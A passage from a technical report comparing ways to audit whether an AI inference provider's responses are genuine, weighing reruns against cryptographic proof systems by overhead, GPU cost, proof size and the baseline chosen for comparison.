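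Traffic is also growing quickly. *Inference is Accelerating* (Vickery and Sarracino, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services handled more tokens in the first three months of 2026 than in all previous years combined. A provider that proved a fixed share of its responses would need more GPUs as traffic grew. A provider that proved 459 responses a day would not, but its checks would become less likely to catch any given number of false responses, because 1% of a larger service is more responses.

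### Changes to production

A slowdown in the serving software affects every response, including those nobody checks. In the example, a 5% slowdown would require 65 to 100 more GPUs, about as many as proving 0.1% of the requests would require.

Serving an integer surrogate could cost much more than proving 0.1% of responses. If a provider's output fell to 58% of its previous level, as in Sable's comparison with SGLang, it would need about 1,000 to 1,500 extra GPUs, roughly ten times as many as the proofs would use. Better software might recover much of the lost output, since engineers have spent years tuning SGLang and the surrogate's software is new.

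Keeping the floating-point model avoids that expense. FlashProve-Next can prove such a model's replies, but so slowly that Song proposes auditing at most 1% of them. The overhead measured on a very small model was about 103 times, and at that rate auditing 1% of replies would roughly double the provider's computing.

Reruns need smaller changes. Token-DiFR requires the provider to accept a seed and disclose its sampling method, neither of which slows the model. For a bit-exact rerun, the provider logs the batch sizes and keeps its fast kernels, but the auditor has to repeat the whole batch. Checking one request from a batch of 64 therefore takes 64 requests' worth of work, close to the overhead of a FlashProve proof. The auditor can avoid most of this waste by checking all 64 requests, but they may share the same fault, so they provide less evidence than 64 independent samples.

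An auditor who reruns a large model also needs enough GPUs to hold it. The vLLM setup in FlashProve's comparison used eight H100s, while FlashProve runs on one. Eight H100s could rerun the 459 requests in under ten seconds and then be idle for the rest of the day. For a small sample, the equipment, secure room and staff would cost far more than the computing.

### The methods side by side

The table compares two kinds of rerun with three proof systems. "Overhead" is the extra computation per checked token, relative to running the model on it.

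| | Token-DiFR | Bit-exact rerun | Sable | FlashProve | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs the weights | Provider and auditor, or a shared facility | Provider and auditor, or a shared facility | Provider, but the proofs gradually reveal them | Provider | Provider |
| What the auditor must trust | Its copy of the model and its computers | The same, plus any emulator it uses | The cryptography and the checking program | The cryptography and the checking program | The cryptography and the checking program |
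| Guarantee | Measured error rates for the deviations tested | Exact match, with no margin for rounding | Proven, for the whole reply | Proven, for one token by default | Proven only for deviations above a threshold, 50% by default |
| Floating-point noise | Tolerates it | Reproduces it | Avoids it with an integer surrogate | Avoids it with an integer surrogate | Allows for it with calculated limits |
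| Overhead | 0.2–0.33 for replies, about 1 for prompts | About 1, but for the whole batch; far more with emulation | 41–50 against its own software, about 90 against SGLang (Qwen2.5-32B) | 72–94 against prefill | About 103 against generation |
| Data per response | Tokens and seed | Tokens, seed, batch sizes and a hash | 106–477 MiB (up to four texts per proof) | 18.78 MB | About 8 MiB |
| Auditor's work | One prefill pass | A full rerun on the same type of GPU, or emulation | 19–56 s on one processor core | 17 s on 24 threads, 21 s on one | About 10 ms for one type of proof |
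| Largest model tested | 30 billion weights | Large mixtures of experts; 4 billion weights with emulation | 32 billion weights | 400 billion weights, 16 billion per token | 0.6 billion weights for a complete proof |
| Longest text | Replies averaging up to 500 tokens | About 120,000 tokens; 4,000 with emulation | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 152 tokens in the first complete proof |
| Changes to production | Accept a seed and disclose the sampling method | Log batch sizes, keep old software, avoid a few kernels | Serve the surrogate | Serve the surrogate, or leave some replies unproved | Record internal values; change some settings and the sampling rule |

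No method in the table is best on every measure. FlashProve has proved the computation of the largest model while keeping the weights secret, but only with short texts. Bit-exact reruns have handled the longest texts, but they require giving someone other than the provider access to the weights. The overheads are measured against different baselines, so they can't be compared directly.

### Which baseline?

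Proving overhead is a ratio, so it rises whenever the serving software gets faster, even if the proof takes exactly as long as before. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens with Qwen2.5-32B takes 92.5 seconds. Its overhead could be any of these:

| What the 92.5 seconds is compared with | Overhead |
|---|---|
| Generating 4,096 tokens with Sable's software, 32 requests at once | about 10 |
| Reading the prompt and generating 16 tokens with Sable's software | 50 |
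| The same work with SGLang and 8-bit numbers | about 90 |
| Reading 4,096 tokens with SGLang, without generating any | about 200 |

All four figures are correct, and a reader who sees only one of them could be badly misled.

The number of simultaneous requests has an even larger effect. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives results that the benchmarking organisation MLCommons published on 23 November 2026 for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system generated about 48,900 tokens a second, but the first token took more than nine seconds for one request in ten. With five requests, it generated 804 tokens a second, and the first token took no more than 0.2 seconds for nine in ten. The system therefore generated 61 times as many tokens a second under the heavier load. A prover with an overhead of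 90 relative to that rate would have an overhead of only 1.5 relative to the rate with five requests.

The overhead of a check also depends on how well the software it is compared against has been tuned. Doubleword's *Throughputmaxxing* describes how engineers raised the output of DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 3,201 tokens per second per GPU, 2.2 times the untuned figure. A 90-fold overhead relative to the untuned software would be about 200-fold relative to the tuned version.

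A frontier provider should measure the overhead of proofs against its own serving software at its usual load, because GPUs that are making proofs can't serve customers at the same time. It has strong reasons to tune that software and keep its servers busy, so its overhead is probably higher than the published figures for similar traffic. New hardware could raise the overhead further, because much of the recent progress in AI chips has been in multiplying low-precision matrices, which helps serving more than proving. Provers spend much of their time on integer arithmetic and moving data through memory.

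Provers are also getting faster, as FlashProve's gain over zkLLM showed. Sable's developers predicted from the hardware's speed that their 4,096-token proof would take about 38 seconds. The actual prover takes 2.45 times as long as predicted at that length and 1.56 times as long at 16,384 tokens. The developers consider the prediction accurate only to within a factor of two, but the gap suggests that better engineering could still save a good deal of time.

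Attestable, a company that announced a proof system in August 2026, reports similar speeds. According to noze, the system proves 53 tokens a second for one 16,000-token text on one H100, and 77 a second for four 4,000-token texts. Its proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 MiB and take less than a second to check, far less than Sable's or FlashProve's. The system calculates most operations in floating point but converts matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers, so it doesn't prove an ordinary floating-point model either.

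Attestable was tested on Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion weights. Its time divided by model size, as in the earlier comparison of provers, is 0.4 to 0.6 seconds per billion weights per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes 0.56 seconds in full batches, and Sable takes 0.5 to 0.75 seconds on Qwen2.5-32B. Because three separately developed systems have reached about the same speed, this measure is more useful for planning than any overhead ratio. A provider can multiply this time by its model's active weights and its traffic, then compare the result with the GPUs it already runs.

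With a prover ten times as fast, proving all the traffic in the example would take 10,500 GPUs instead of 105,000. That is still five to eight times as many as the service uses, so a provider would prove only a sample.
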